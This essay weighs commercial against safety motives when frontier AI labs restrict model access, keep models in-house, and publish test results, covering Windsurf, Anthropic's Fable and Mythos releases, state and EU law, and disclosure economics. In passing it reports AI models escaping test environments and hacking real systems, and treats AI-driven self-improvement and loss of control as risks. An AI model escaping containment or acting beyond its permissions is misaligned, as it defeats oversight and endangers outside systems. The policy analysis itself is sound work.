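The clearest case of a frontier lab withholding a model from a competitor involves Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI coding tool. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. The American Bazaar reported that when Anthropic released its Claude 4 models that May, Windsurf did not get direct access, while its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot apparently did. In early June Anthropic also cut most of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

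Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that the company had wanted to pay for full capacity. Anthropic replied that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the reports of the purchase as the main reason for the cut and said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Limited computing capacity was another reason. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent at that point. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

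Kaplan's account that the cut was aimed at OpenAI, a rival lab, fits the facts better than foreclosure to protect Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic had launched that February. Cursor, Devin and Copilot also competed with Claude Code, and Anthropic kept supplying them. Capacity alone cannot explain why Windsurf was the one to lose out, and neither side mentioned safety.

Windsurf suffered limited damage. It soon found other providers for the Claude 3 models, though not for Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reported that Windsurf also removed free users' direct access to the affected models and offered customers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three-quarters of the usual rate.

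### One model, sold as Fable and as Mythos

Anthropic's Windsurf decision was commercial, and the company explained it that way. The restrictions on its 2026 releases are harder to interpret because they have a serious safety reason and would also help Anthropic's own businesses.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some of the safeguards lifted. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and redirect them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did.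 The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore redirected most of Fable's biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and admitted that the safeguards were too broad.

A company that wanted to slow down other drug developers would also choose these safeguards. Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio two months earlier. In its launch announcement, it reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 protein targets in one study had yielded strong drug candidates, which it was investigating. Other drug companies got Fable and a promise that some researchers could join an access programme "in the coming weeks".

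Both explanations fit. Anthropic can supervise a small team of its own far more closely than thousands of strangers, so a lab with no commercial interest in drugs might have set the same limits, but so might a lab that cared only about its drug candidates.

Fable's limits on building frontier AI models mix safety and competitive motives more openly, although the competitors here are other labs, not downstream firms. In the model's system card, which describes its testing and safeguards, Anthropic warned of speeding up developers that might lack "commensurate safeguards". In the same paragraph, Anthropic notes that its terms of service already ban using Claude to build competing models, and it later calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson also cited national security.

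At first Anthropic meant to hide these limits from users. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable would stay in place but become less effective, for example through changes to the user's request. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users protested, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Whatever the motive, giving a rival worse service that it cannot detect is a particularly effective way to raise its costs, since it may keep paying and blame its own engineers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, allows that Anthropic's motive may have been partly competitive and partly about safety, and considers the limits legitimate either way.

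### Telling safety from profit

Outsiders can see who gets a model and when, but not why a lab restricts it. We should expect a lab to sort applicants by how likely they are to misuse the model or let it leak if its reason is safety, and by how much they compete with its own businesses if its reason is profit.

One is whether the lab's own business gets the version it keeps from competitors. If it does not, foreclosure is an unlikely motive, because the lab has given up the advantage too. If it does, the lab must argue that its own staff are safer users than outsiders. That argument is reasonable if the danger is bioweapons, but weaker if the danger is that the model itself misbehaves. Anthropic's protein designers got Mythos 5. Its researchers also used the model extensively before the release, while Fable's users faced limits on frontier AI development. In a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes,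 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the leading lab stop using its best model for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it.

The most informative check is whether equally careful competitors get the model. Ideally, this would compare two applicants with the same security, staff screening and laboratory practices, one that competes with the lab's drug programme and one, perhaps a university, that does not. If only the university gets access, safety is a poor explanation. This comparison would require a list of applicants that includes those the lab turned down. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the September 2026 models, reports that the first life scientists have joined its access programme but does not name them. The limits on frontier AI development do poorly on this check because they cover outside developers whether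 or not their safeguards match Anthropic's, though Anthropic could hardly verify another lab's safeguards from that lab's requests.

The dates show how long any head start lasts. A delay of a few weeks is innocent if the lab is setting up vetting, but it would be much more suspicious if the delay recurred with each new model and ended only after the lab's own project had passed the stage where the model helps. The table gives the sequence for the three releases that followed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to a limited group of cyber defenders and software providers in April 2026.

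| Release | Outside life scientists | Anthropic's own use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Waiting for an access programme | Its protein designers already use the model |
| Mythos 5.1, September | The first participants have access; US organisations only | It tests the model on protein design; Claude Security runs on it |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Researchers can apply for access | Claude Security runs on it |

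The gap narrowed over these months, which fits the safety explanation better than a lasting attempt to hold back competitors. Outsiders also cannot attribute all of the delay to Anthropic. *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions that export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored access for some US organisations after the government approved it. Anthropic also developed the life-science programme with the government, which leaves it less room to pick participants for commercial reasons. However, a drug company that competes with Anthropic could still wait longer than others, because being able to apply does not guarantee access.

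Anthropic also competes with security companies by selling Claude Security, which scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs. The product is closer to Claude Code than to a drug programme. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Claude Security ran on Mythos 5.1 and was available to all customers on its enterprise plan. Security companies in Anthropic's general vetting programme could get only its less capable Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards, although a smaller group of partners had used earlier Mythos models. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason for this difference, because a customer who receives a list of repairs has less control over the model than one who can give it any instruction. By November security companies could apply for Mythos 5.2, so Claude Security's head start lasted about two to three months.

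### Competing labs and open-weight models

The case for foreclosure is weakest when the refused customer can use another model. Suppose half of the rival drug firm's lost sales would still move to the lab, but a substitute model cuts those lost sales from 200 to 20. Refusing then earns the lab 6 and costs it 40. With these margins, refusing pays only if the rival loses more than about 133 in sales. In Hart and Tirole's economic model, a merged company that faces a second supplier still sells to the rival, offering what the other supplier would offer at a slightly lower price. A lab that refuses a competitor with good alternatives is probably not doing so to protect its downstream profits.

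Customers have had such alternatives for general work since at least 2024. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) found in *Contested Ground* that many models had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 by autumn 2024 and that business customers were using several suppliers at once. Three of the four authors had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and the fourth has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic. More recent scores also suggest that customers have alternatives. In Anthropic's own comparison of November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 64.8%, but Gemini came first on a test of business workflows.

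Advanced biology and cybersecurity are different, because other labs restrict these capabilities too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber models for vetted researchers and partners. A company that one lab turns down may have trouble finding a substitute, even though several labs have a suitable model. Each lab gains more commercially from restricting access when the others do too, even without an agreement between them.

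A drug company that a lab refuses to supply can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose developers cannot take back copies already downloaded. These have generally trailed the best closed models, so the refusal still hurts the company, but less than it otherwise would. Open-weight models also weaken the safety case for refusing. If a drug company can download a model that is nearly as good at designing proteins, so can someone who wants to make a pathogen, and the lab protects the public less by withholding its own. The lab's safety and commercial reasons for refusing are therefore both strongest when its model is well ahead of anything else available.

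## Profiting from a model that is never released

A lab that refuses to supply one competitor still has other customers. If it owns businesses that can use the model, it could refuse everyone and still make money. A lab that only sells access cannot do this, because a model it never releases brings in no fees.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment, or in-house use, as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report, written for Apollo Research, which studies AI risk, predicts that labs will release less of their best work, partly to automate their own researchers' jobs and partly to keep strong models away from competitors. Selling access could then "quickly pale in comparison" with what a lab gains by using the model itself.

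### When keeping a model pays

The lab's businesses can go on using a model after its release, so what they lose through a release is only the advantage of having the model to themselves. Let *A* be what they earn in a year when nobody else has it, *B* what they earn when everyone does, and *R* the yearly profit from selling access. Never releasing the model pays if

*A* − *B* > *R*.

In the earlier example, each week without a release cost the lab $100 million, or $5.2 billion a year. Its trading desk gained $700 million in eight weeks from being the only trader with the model. Even if that advantage lasted all year, it would be worth $4.55 billion, so the lab would eventually release the model. Real drug programmes are much further from making it more profitable to withhold a model than to release it. Anthropic, whose sales run to billions of dollars a month, would hardly withhold its main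 product to benefit a startup the size of Coefficient Bio, though it might withhold a specialised biology model that few customers would buy.

The calculation changes if the lab cannot safely release the model, because *R* is then zero. This may already be common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely, and some people inside and outside the labs were debating whether to reserve future models for in-house use. A lab with a trading desk could still earn money from such a model, so it would be under less pressure to release it too early but would also have less reason to pay for repairs.

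So far, there is evidence that companies have long delayed releasing models, but not that they have permanently withheld them for profit. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept its voice-copying model, Voice Engine, unreleased for over a year, a delay they describe as cautious. Their closest example of a company keeping a model for its other businesses is Meta's TestGen-LLM, which wrote software tests for Instagram and Facebook, but it was a programming tool, not a frontier model.

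### Fewer misusers and fewer testers

Keeping a model in-house stops the public from misusing it, but the lab's own staff often get a more dangerous version. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that labs internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. A drug programme would have good reason to want one, because safeguards against bioweapons can also block legitimate drug research. But a thief or disgruntled employee who obtained the model would face few safeguards.

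A lab that never releases its model also loses the help of outsiders who find faults. Suppose 50 drug scientists send the model 10,000 requests a day, or 3.65 million in a year, and never see a certain kind of serious failure. By a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, the lab can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.8 per million. If the lab then released the model and the public sent 100 million requests a day, there could still be up to about 80 failures a day at that rate. The number could be even higher, because drug scientists ask about a narrow range of subjects. A year of in-house use without such a failure is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe for other uses.

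Some dangers do not depend on outside users. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some of them hacked into real systems. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

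### What the law requires before a release

Three sets of rules matter most for in-house use, and they attach different duties to training, using and releasing a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to "large developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,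 or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model or a model that evades control.

In-house use triggers lighter duties. Large developers must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from in-house use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the in-house assessments public, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. The analysis also lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

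New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act requires the same frameworks and public reports as SB 53. Kwon and Casper find that the two laws impose nearly identical duties for in-house use. But the RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. Large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services before doing any of these things, though they need not list the models they use in-house.

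Both states require a lab to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. New York may define it first, because its financial regulator has broad power to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU AI Act is harder to apply. It covers an AI system once a company places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". For general-purpose models, whose obligations began in August 2025, the act mentions only placing on the market. Kwon and Casper think that most in-house models are still covered because Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.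 The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. They must give regulators a detailed report on the model only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators will mostly see only the company's general safety framework for models that stay in-house. But their reading of Recital 97 would seem to require the detailed report for these models as well.

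| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a general safety framework | Starting to train a frontier model | The same, with a link to New York | Having a high-risk general-purpose model within the act's scope |
| Report on the particular model | Release; the report is public | Release; the report is public | Placing on the market, which may include in-house use; the report goes to the regulator |
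| Send summaries of risk from in-house use | In-house use; confidential | In-house use; confidential | No separate duty |
| Report serious incidents | An incident, before or after release; 15 days | An incident, before or after release; 72 hours | An incident, before or after release, if the model is in scope |

### A year inside a drug programme

Suppose a large Californian lab trains a model above the SB 53 threshold. Throughout 2027, only the scientists in its own drug programme use the model, and they design several promising compounds with it.

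Under SB 53 the lab publishes nothing about this model. The lab's general framework has to cover in-house use but need not mention the drug programme. California's emergency office would normally receive four confidential summaries of the lab's assessments over the year, assuming it carries any out. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators get neither the underlying test data nor an independent way to check the summaries. If the scientists train the model further on new laboratory results every week, a summary sent in April may be out of date by May. Giving an outside chemist a login for drug work would trigger a public report, but selling a compound to another drug company would not, because the buyer doesn't get the model.

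The lab's legal structure might also affect whether it must publish a report. If the programme belongs to a subsidiary, SB 53 counts the subsidiary as an affiliate when adding up revenue, but doesn't settle whether it is also a third party. If it is, the lab must publish a report before the subsidiary's scientists start work. A lab that ran the same programme in one of its own departments would not have to publish one.

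The outcome is the same in New York, except that the lab must register and has less time to report an incident. The RAISE Act does not apply if the lab develops and runs the model entirely outside the state.

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends on where the scientists work and what counts as an internal process. A programme run entirely from California may fall outside the act. If the scientists are in Copenhagen, the lab could argue that drug design is internal and that it will not supply a product for years. A regulator could reply that the work is essential to a product the lab intends to sell. The act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper would not extend this exemption to commercial AI development. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model used in a commercial drug programme should not qualify. A version built only to study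 proteins would have a stronger claim.

A lab could therefore profit from a model for a year without the public learning that the model exists. Oversight has still improved since April 2025, when Stix and colleagues wrote that the governance of in-house use appeared to be absent. They recommended that labs test for dangerous behaviour before in-house use, set rules on who may use a model and for what, create an internal oversight board, and share safety documents with cleared staff and government agencies. The two state laws cover parts of these recommendations, but not the rules on permitted uses, which would matter most for a lab with several businesses.

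### What labs disclose about unreleased models

Much of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from their achievements and accidents. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mills also attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

Labs volunteer some information. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, with such documents, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

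In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full in-house use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. The passage CyberScoop quotes from his essay leaves out the model's name and which staff could still use it. The second omission matters for a lab with a drug programme, because "limited use" could mean use by a few safety researchers or by a commercial team. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access", so they could find out which it was if that access extends to the company's other businesses.

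### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal limit on one kind of in-house use. A lab that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and safety and security work is exempt.

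As described, the wait would not apply to commercial in-house use. Anthropic's version covers research "aimed at improving capabilities of future models" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A drug programme or trading desk could use the new model on the first day. Either might get more computing power than usual, since some of the lab's researchers would be barred from using the model. The trading desk in the earlier example would make about $1.1 billion from a 90-day head start. This gap could make labs with other businesses more willing to accept the wait, but it would also mean heavy commercial use in the weeks when the lab knows least about the model.

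The boundary between drug research and model development could also be hard to enforce. A drug programme produces laboratory results that could help train the next model, and a lab might describe the work of collecting them as drug research.

Other parts of the proposal would apply to the drug programme. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that labs would have to assess the risks, with outside oversight, every time they started training a model or using one in-house. In Parekh's account, testers could block releases and internal training. It is less clear whether they could also stop a model's commercial use inside the lab. A separate principle would block the "deployment" of models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities, but whether it covered such use would largely depend on whether the law defined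 that word as SB 53 does.

### What a business adds to in-house research

Labs already use their strongest models in-house without owning a drug company. AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code even before 2026, according to a statement by Amodei that Kwon and Casper cite. Using a model for AI research can be riskier than using it for drug design, because a model that helps build its successor may be able to change code and start training runs. Fifty drug scientists using the model would add little to that risk. The objection that downstream businesses change little is therefore mostly right about the danger of losing control of a model.

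A lab that only sells access to its models earns money from its research mainly when it releases something, so it eventually has to show its work to outsiders. Investors can fund a delay, as they do for Safe Superintelligence, a startup that plans to release no product before it has built a superhuman AI. A profitable trading desk could fund a delay for as long as the profits lasted, so the lab wouldn't need patient investors.

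Some of those profits would also depend on secrecy. A lab gains prestige by announcing that its unreleased model has proved a theorem, but a trading desk that explained how it was using a new model would help competitors copy its methods. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can. A lab with a trading desk would have a financial reason to redact liberally, although there is no public evidence that any lab has done so.

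Downstream businesses also expose people outside the lab to the effects of an unreleased model. Patients in clinical trials take compounds it designed, and other investors take the other side of its trades. These people have no access to the model and may not know it exists. Drug regulators provide a substantial check on medicines by reviewing trial plans and results before a product goes on sale. But they review the drug rather than the model, and a model that designs a safe drug can also be capable of helping someone design a pathogen.

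Secrecy can weaken the threat of lawsuits too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's view that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but doubts that liability is enough by itself. A patient injured by a drug can sue its maker whichever model designed it, so owning the maker gives the lab more to lose. A market crash or a leaked pathogen design is much harder to trace to a model that nobody outside the lab has heard of. In the earlier example, the lab bore 10% of the harm from a disaster, and eight more weeks of testing saved it $200 million. If victims could trace only half of such disasters to the lab, its expected share would fall towards 5% and the saving towards $100 million.

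## Publishing test results that also reveal business prospects

When a lab releases a frontier model, it usually publishes its test results in a system card. Some of these tests measure skills that a downstream business could sell. A model that can find the mistake in an experiment with a dangerous virus can probably also find mistakes in a gene therapy company's experiments. A high score on such a test is therefore evidence both of a hazard and of good prospects for a drug programme built on the model. A lab that only sells access to its model thinks mainly about how customers and regulators will read the score, but a lab that owns the drug programme also has to think about competing drug companies.

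### What labs publish

System cards mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Some labs also publish risk reports, in which they use the test results to argue how likely their models are to cause serious harm. Outside evaluators such as METR also test some models, but the public usually learns about their work from a short passage in the lab's system card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that these passages often give little detail about methods, and that by some analyses the quality of such reporting has declined.

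In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards and their accompanying pages, about 476,000 words in total. They still found the models hard to compare, because labs choose different tests and may use different versions, tools or settings even on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also warns that a complete description doesn't make a test a good one.

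The broadest measure of openness is an annual index that scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from harder questions. The team changed the questions that year and raised the standard for several of them, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those the team contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%. Most companies published test results, but few gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model trained on the questions will score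 too well.

A more recent audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), focuses on safety. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the grades are the reviewers' judgements rather than measurements. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, xAI a D and DeepSeek a D−. No company got higher than a C+ for risk assessment. The reviewers found that almost no lab had an independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also indicated that outside testing finished only after a period of broad in-house use.

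Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek each share an owner with another business, and their grades for information sharing range from near the top to the bottom. This range is no evidence that a sister company by itself makes a lab secretive, but with only three labs, a real effect would be easy to miss.

### Why silence should fail, and why it often works

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies with something to sell will disclose everything, even if no law requires it. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a seller withholds is unfavourable, which is enough to make the seller disclose it.

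Suppose customers would pay a lab between $0 and $100 million, depending on how its model did in safety tests. Every amount is equally likely, and only the lab knows its results. If no lab published, customers would pay each one the average, $50 million. Every lab with results worth more than that would then do better by publishing. Customers would conclude that an unpublished result was worth between $0 and $50 million, and would pay a silent lab $25 million. Labs with results worth between $25 million and $50 million would then gain by publishing too, and customers would pay the remaining silent labs only $12.5 million. This continues until only the lab with the worst possible results has nothing to gain from publishing.

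Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that the process stops early if publishing is costly, for example because it helps competitors. Suppose it costs the lab 20. If every lab worth less than some amount *t* stays silent, customers pay a silent lab *t*/2 on average. A lab worth exactly *t* has no preference between publishing and silence when

*t* − 20 = *t*/2,

so *t* is 40. Labs worth less than 40 stay silent, and customers pay them 20. A lab worth 38 would like to separate itself from the worst ones, but publishing would leave it with only 18. At a cost of 50 or more, no lab would publish.

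Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) gives another reason to withhold results. Publishing is free again, but outsiders cannot tell whether a silent lab has any results. Suppose a quarter of labs never ran the tests and cannot prove it, and labs that ran them but are worth less than 33 stay silent too. Half of the silent labs then have no results and are worth 50 on average, while the other half have results and are worth about 17 on average. Customers therefore pay a silent lab 33, so a lab worth less than that has no reason to publish.

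| What the results are worth ($m) | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 20 | A quarter of labs never ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Publishes, gets 10 | Silent, gets 20 | Silent, gets 33 |
| 30 | Publishes, gets 30 | Silent, gets 20 | Silent, gets 33 |
| 38 | Publishes, gets 38 | Silent, gets 20 | Publishes, gets 38 |
| 80 | Publishes, gets 80 | Publishes, keeps 60 | Publishes, gets 80 |

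The labs with the worst results gain from both complications. The price of a lab worth 10 doubles when publishing is costly for every lab, because customers know the lab might have a harmless reason for not publishing.

All three versions assume that readers can check what a company publishes and that they notice what it leaves out. Neither assumption is safe for AI. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders cannot confirm that the lab tested the same system they are using, or that its test record is complete. A careful lab benefits less from publishing good results if it can't prove they are genuine. People are also less suspicious of silence than Milgrom's buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play the disclosure game for money, and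 found that players who received no information guessed too generously about what the other side was hiding. A reader with 476,000 words of system cards to get through may not notice that a test is missing.

The transparency scores are consistent with companies facing only mild embarrassment when they disclose little. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

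### One score, two audiences

Owning a downstream business can add the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model. Suppose publishing biology results costs labs with drug programmes 20 and other labs nothing, and customers know which labs own drug programmes. A lab with results worth 30 publishes them if it only sells access, but withholds them if it owns a drug programme.

Nobody has measured this cost for an AI lab. It is probably small for a model that is already on sale, since a competing drug company can try the model itself. It would be larger for a model that the lab keeps in-house, because the score may be the only thing competitors can learn about it. The cost also depends on the result. A poor biology score reveals nothing useful to competitors, while an exceptional one could show them that a whole line of research has become practical. The labs with the most hazardous models would then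 have the strongest commercial reason to withhold their results, and a regulator could not tell whether a lab that did so was concealing a dangerous ability or protecting an ordinary trade secret.

A lab can publish some of what it learns from testing and withhold the rest. Dye's later paper, *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), explains why managers would disclose selectively when revealing some of what they know would reduce the company's future earnings. A lab could publish its conclusion that a model is safe to release but leave out how it reached that conclusion. But the details worth hiding from competitors overlap with the ones outsiders need to check the conclusion. Testers use careful instructions, extra tools and repeated attempts to get the best performance out of a model, a process called elicitation. A full account of how they did this for a virology test would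 also be useful to a drug company.

Labs left such details out of their 2025 reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the chemical and biological tests of three models against a list of details readers would need. The best-documented test for each model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, or named a result that would have changed the lab's conclusion.

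Small omissions can change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which made o3 look no better. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one right answer. On the version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind reported Gemini's scores without any from human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests.

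There is not enough evidence to blame drug businesses for these gaps. Anthropic published its report almost a year before it bought Coefficient Bio, and the recommended version of the virology test did not exist when OpenAI published its report. Labs also have good reasons to keep test questions private, since some are dangerous and all stop being useful if they end up in training data. Google DeepMind, whose sister company develops drugs, met the fewest criteria, but three reports are too few to separate the effect of ownership from other differences between the labs.

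A drug programme can also give a lab reason to publish more. Anthropic advertised its protein designers' results with Mythos 5, presumably because they impress customers and investors. A lab that owns a drug programme would like people to believe that its model is very good at biology but no help with bioweapons, so it gains most by publishing only the results that support this belief. Labs already tend to publish selectively, even without a drug programme. A survey of 30 AI agents found that developers share a lot about what the agents can do but withhold evidence about safety, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

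### Judges with a stake

Labs run most of the tests on their own models, so having more at stake could affect the results they get as well as whether they publish them. Finance and medicine provide better evidence on this than AI does, because researchers in those fields can compare evaluators who had a stake in the outcome with evaluators who did not.

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), by Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, compares "buy" recommendations by underwriters' stock analysts with those by other analysts for companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. An underwriter is the bank that sells a company's shares to the public for the first time, and its analysts often went on to recommend the same shares to investors. In the first month in which they were free to comment, the lead underwriters' analysts issued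 about 50% more "buy" recommendations than other analysts did. Over the following year, the shares they recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by other analysts, after allowing for company size.

The banks gave better advice about companies that other banks had underwritten than about companies they had underwritten themselves, which suggests that the relationship, rather than poor judgement, skewed their recommendations. An innocent explanation is still possible, because a bank that honestly overrates a company is more likely to win its business. Investors discounted the underwriters' recommendations when they came out, but not by enough. This is evidence against the idea that readers of a system card can simply correct for the lab's interests.

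Moody's, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, is closer to the case of a lab and its sister company. Between 2001 and 2010 it had two large, stable shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together held almost a quarter of it. *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (2017), by Simi Kedia, Shivaram Rajgopal and Xing Zhou, compared Moody's ratings with those its competitor Standard & Poor's gave the same borrowers. Moody's ratings were more favourable, relative to Standard & Poor's, for companies in which its two shareholders had important investments. Moody's earned nothing extra from those investments, so the study suggests that a common owner's interests can influence people whose job is to be impartial. It can't show how that influence worked, or whether anyone asked for a favour.

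Drug trials suggest that a well-run test can still be biased. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017) for the Cochrane Collaboration, which summarises medical evidence. Studies paid for by a drug or device maker were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Yet they were no worse on most standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and were somewhat better at hiding from patients and doctors who got which treatment. The bias probably comes from choices those checks miss, such as which rival treatment to test against and at what dose. Similarly, a lab could run a biology benchmark correctly but choose the version on which its model looks harmless.

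Making researchers commit to their choices in advance may help. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure publicly before they had results, only two did. Ordinary treatment of heart disease had also improved, leaving new treatments less to add, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The trials were publicly funded, so any bias that registration corrected was not purely commercial. A lab could copy the practice by announcing, before it trains a model, which tests it will run and what result would stop a release.

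### What the 2003 settlement changed

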